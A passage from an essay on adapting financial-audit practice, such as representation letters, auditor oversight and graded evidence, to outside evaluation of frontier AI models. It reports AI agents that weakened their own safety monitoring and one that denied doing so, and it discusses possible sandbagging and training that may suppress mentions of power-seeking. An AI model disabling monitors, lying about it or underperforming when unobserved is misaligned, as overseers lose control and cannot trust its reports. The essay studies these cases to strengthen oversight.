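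The IAASB also addresses assessors who work from public information and have no relationship with the company. They may be unable to get any written representations, as METR presumably was when it tested Chinese models without their developers' involvement. Assessors who then lack sufficient evidence must qualify their conclusion, disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

The arrangement in financial auditing isn't ideal either, because the audited company pays the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades auditor independence from 0 to 3. Self-review gets the lowest grade. The highest requires that someone other than the company appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable access, so a separate organisation paid by the company falls short of it. Financial auditors can enforce access, which METR can't, although METR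 takes no payment from developers. AI evaluation would do better to adopt financial auditing's access rights than its payment arrangement.

Brundage and colleagues propose a PCAOB-style nonprofit that would serve as an "auditor of auditors". It would set standards for frontier AI auditors, inspect their work, and fine those that seriously broke the rules or refer them for enforcement. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether she reached the same result. A government would have final approval of the standards, but the body could pay more than a government agency and so compete for technical staff.

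The industry, the auditors or a single government could come to control such a body. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues would give it several sources of funding, put many people from outside both industries on its board, and let several governments appoint and remove board members. Those safeguards seem sensible, although governments that disagree about AI may also disagree about the board. The proposal also depends on legislation that could take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want customers, investors and insurers to press for compliance with voluntary standards. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends one such standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result.

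The PCAOB's record is a reason to expect only modest results from an AI equivalent. The PCAOB existed during much of the Satyam fraud, and the Indian audit firms changed how they confirmed cash only after it and the SEC had penalised them. A similar body for AI would probably be better at improving routine work across many evaluations than at catching a determined liar in one of them.

### What the developer itself doesn't know

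A finance director who doubts the inventory figure can send someone to count the boxes, but no one at Halden can open the model's files and list what it has learned. Halden's records show what its staff did to the model, and its tests show how the model behaved in certain situations, but there may be no record anywhere of how it would behave in others.

A test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research shows how this limits an honest answer. OpenAI reports that Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning traces contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, while none of the comparison samples did. OpenAI could sign a letter confirming both results, but it couldn't use them to confirm that the model would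 never sandbag when it didn't suspect a test.

OpenAI had a similar problem after it discovered the exposed traces. A standard score for how well a monitor can use the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected training, and retraining one smaller model didn't change that model's score. Redwood Research considered this moderately strong evidence that the exposure had done little harm, but described how it could be misleading. If the model mentioned seeking power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked down only those, the model might have learned to stop mentioning it with no visible effect on the overall score. Redwood's reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying.

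So even an honest developer with complete records might be able to offer only a probability. Accountants have a partial answer, because some figures in accounts are also estimates. A bank, for example, has to estimate how many of its loans will not be repaid. Under ISAE 3000, an assessor may ask management to confirm that the significant assumptions behind such estimates are reasonable. Halden could likewise give its estimate, list the tests behind it, and state what result would lead it to revise the estimate.

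After a few years the bank knows how many borrowers failed to repay, so its auditor can judge whether its past estimates were accurate. But Halden gets no such feedback when a model successfully hides something. An evaluator should therefore give less weight to a developer's estimate of a model's hidden tendencies than an auditor would give to an experienced bank's estimate of its losses.

### Records made by AI agents

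In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks, and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding work and that OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and couldn't tell whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

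The agent gave its denial to a human programmer. If she had believed it, she could have signed a sub-certificate stating that monitoring was on, the safety lead could have relied on her, and the chief executive could have signed the letter to the evaluator. All three would have been honest, and each would have repeated the agent's false answer in a separate interview.

Auditors treat a company's internal records as more reliable when the controls over them work well. That reasoning is hard to apply if the agent that writes the records can also change the controls. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each record by who could have altered it without anyone noticing. The table applies their four grades to a search of Halden's reward code.

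| Grade | Evidence that Halden searched the code | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own report that it searched everything | The agent could have made it up |
| 1 | Logs that Halden controls and the agent can't change | Halden's staff could have edited them |
| 2 | Logs that Halden sealed at the time, with an outside witness | Someone could have put false entries in before sealing |
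| 3 | Logs from hardware that can prove which program ran | The search could have covered the wrong files |

Halden's letter already uses a hash to identify the tested checkpoint. Halden could seal its logs the same way, by sending the evaluator a new hash each day, without revealing their contents. The first two grades of evidence depend on the agent being unable to change the log. If the agent can switch off monitoring or edit the files, a log that looks like grade 1 evidence is no better than the agent's own account.

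Even the highest grade doesn't show that the search was complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a project that checked thousands of web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of them. Even a perfectly sealed record of a partial search is misleading if people think the search was complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the check finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out. Halden's letter would benefit from the same statement, since a search that timed out after 60% of the files may otherwise look like a complete search that found nothing.

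Halden might ask more AI agents to check the first one's work. That helps less than it seems to if they are all versions of the same model, because they tend to miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula for how many independent reviewers a group is worth:

effective reviewers = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of reviewers and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent reviewers, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two. Nobody has measured *ρ* for checking reward code. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but this figure comes from a model with assumed inputs, so it isn't an estimate of how real audits perform.

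Their remedy is a reviewer built on different components, such as another company's model or a person who repeats the important checks. A developer may reasonably refuse to send its reward code to a competitor's model, but an evaluator could instead run a downloadable model on Halden's premises, on a computer that Halden's agents can't reach. A person is slower but can repeat a random sample of the search and, unlike the agent, sign for what she found.

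### False comfort or a cheap first step

With so many of these supports missing, one could argue that a signed letter would do more harm than good. Readers may assume that an executive wouldn't sign something false, or that the evaluator must have checked it, much as McKesson's readers may have taken comfort from its officials' inventory certificates. An evaluator with three weeks of access could also lose one of them to negotiating clauses instead of testing. Regulators had let Boeing certify too much of its own work before the 737 MAX disasters, and Brundage and colleagues conclude from this that auditing must be technically rigorous instead of relying on what companies attest.

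Evaluators already rely on developers' statements about training and internal use, whether or not anyone signs them. A letter gathers those statements in one place, gives each a named source, and makes missing answers easier to notice. METR's checklist needed no new law or technology, and it has already led to one important correction. For now, the realistic alternative to a letter is often messages and calls that the public never sees.

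The second argument is stronger, as long as the letter doesn't replace any testing. The risk of false comfort comes mostly from how people use the letter afterwards. Halden could announce that its executives had "certified the model's safety to independent experts", or a government could accept the letter instead of an evaluation. The evaluator can prohibit the announcement in its contract, but it can't stop a government from accepting the letter.

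The evaluator can also show readers how much its conclusion depends on trust. Redwood Research did this in its review of the exposed traces by judging OpenAI's analysis in three ways. The analysis looked very reasonable if readers assumed that the missing information would support OpenAI, somewhat weaker if they used only the evidence OpenAI had provided, and "absolutely not convincing" if they assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to persuade them. Reporting the main conclusions this way would make it much harder for anyone to treat a signature as proof.

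### What can start now

Halden and an evaluator could agree on quite a lot by themselves. The table separates these measures from those that would need a body with authority over many evaluators and those that would need a law.

| What is missing | A contract, now | A standard-setter | A law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions | A list that defines each term, published with the report | Common definitions and a minimum set of statements | A duty to report against them |
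| Outside confirmation | Halden's consent for its cloud company to reply directly to the evaluator | A standard request for chip-hours and dates | A duty on the cloud company to answer even if Halden objects |
| Access | Named records, systems and people, and the right to report a refusal | A rule on when restrictions are too severe to accept the work | Access without an invitation |
| Oversight | A second evaluator who repeats part of the work | Accreditation and inspection of evaluators that volunteer | Power to fine evaluators or ban them |
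| Reliable records | Daily log hashes lodged with the evaluator, and human checks of key searches | A minimum grade of evidence for each type of claim | A duty to keep the records for a fixed period |

The IAASB, the accountants' standard-setter, has recently extended its work to companies' sustainability reports. According to an XRB report on its meeting, it approved ISSA 5000, a standard for checking these reports, which takes effect for periods beginning on or after December 2026. The AUASB notes that this standard, too, makes suitable and available criteria a condition of accepting the work. The approval came in September 2024, after a period of drafting and more than two years before the effective date. If major AI models come out about every 110 days, a developer could release seven between the approval and the effective date.

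The IAASB would therefore be a poor choice to define dangerous capabilities, but it could reasonably set the procedure for obtaining letters and handling refusals, because that procedure has changed little since the 1970s. A technical body could maintain the definitions and revise them more often. Evaluators could use ISAE 3000 without becoming accountants, but anyone claiming to comply with it must follow quality-control and ethical rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. METR or another evaluator could borrow the procedure now without claiming to comply.

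Contracts and voluntary standards can't bind a developer that refuses outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits before buying AI services, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. A government could also make a representation letter a condition of purchase without passing a general law on AI. That condition still wouldn't bind a developer that doesn't sell to governments, or one that keeps its most capable model for its own staff.
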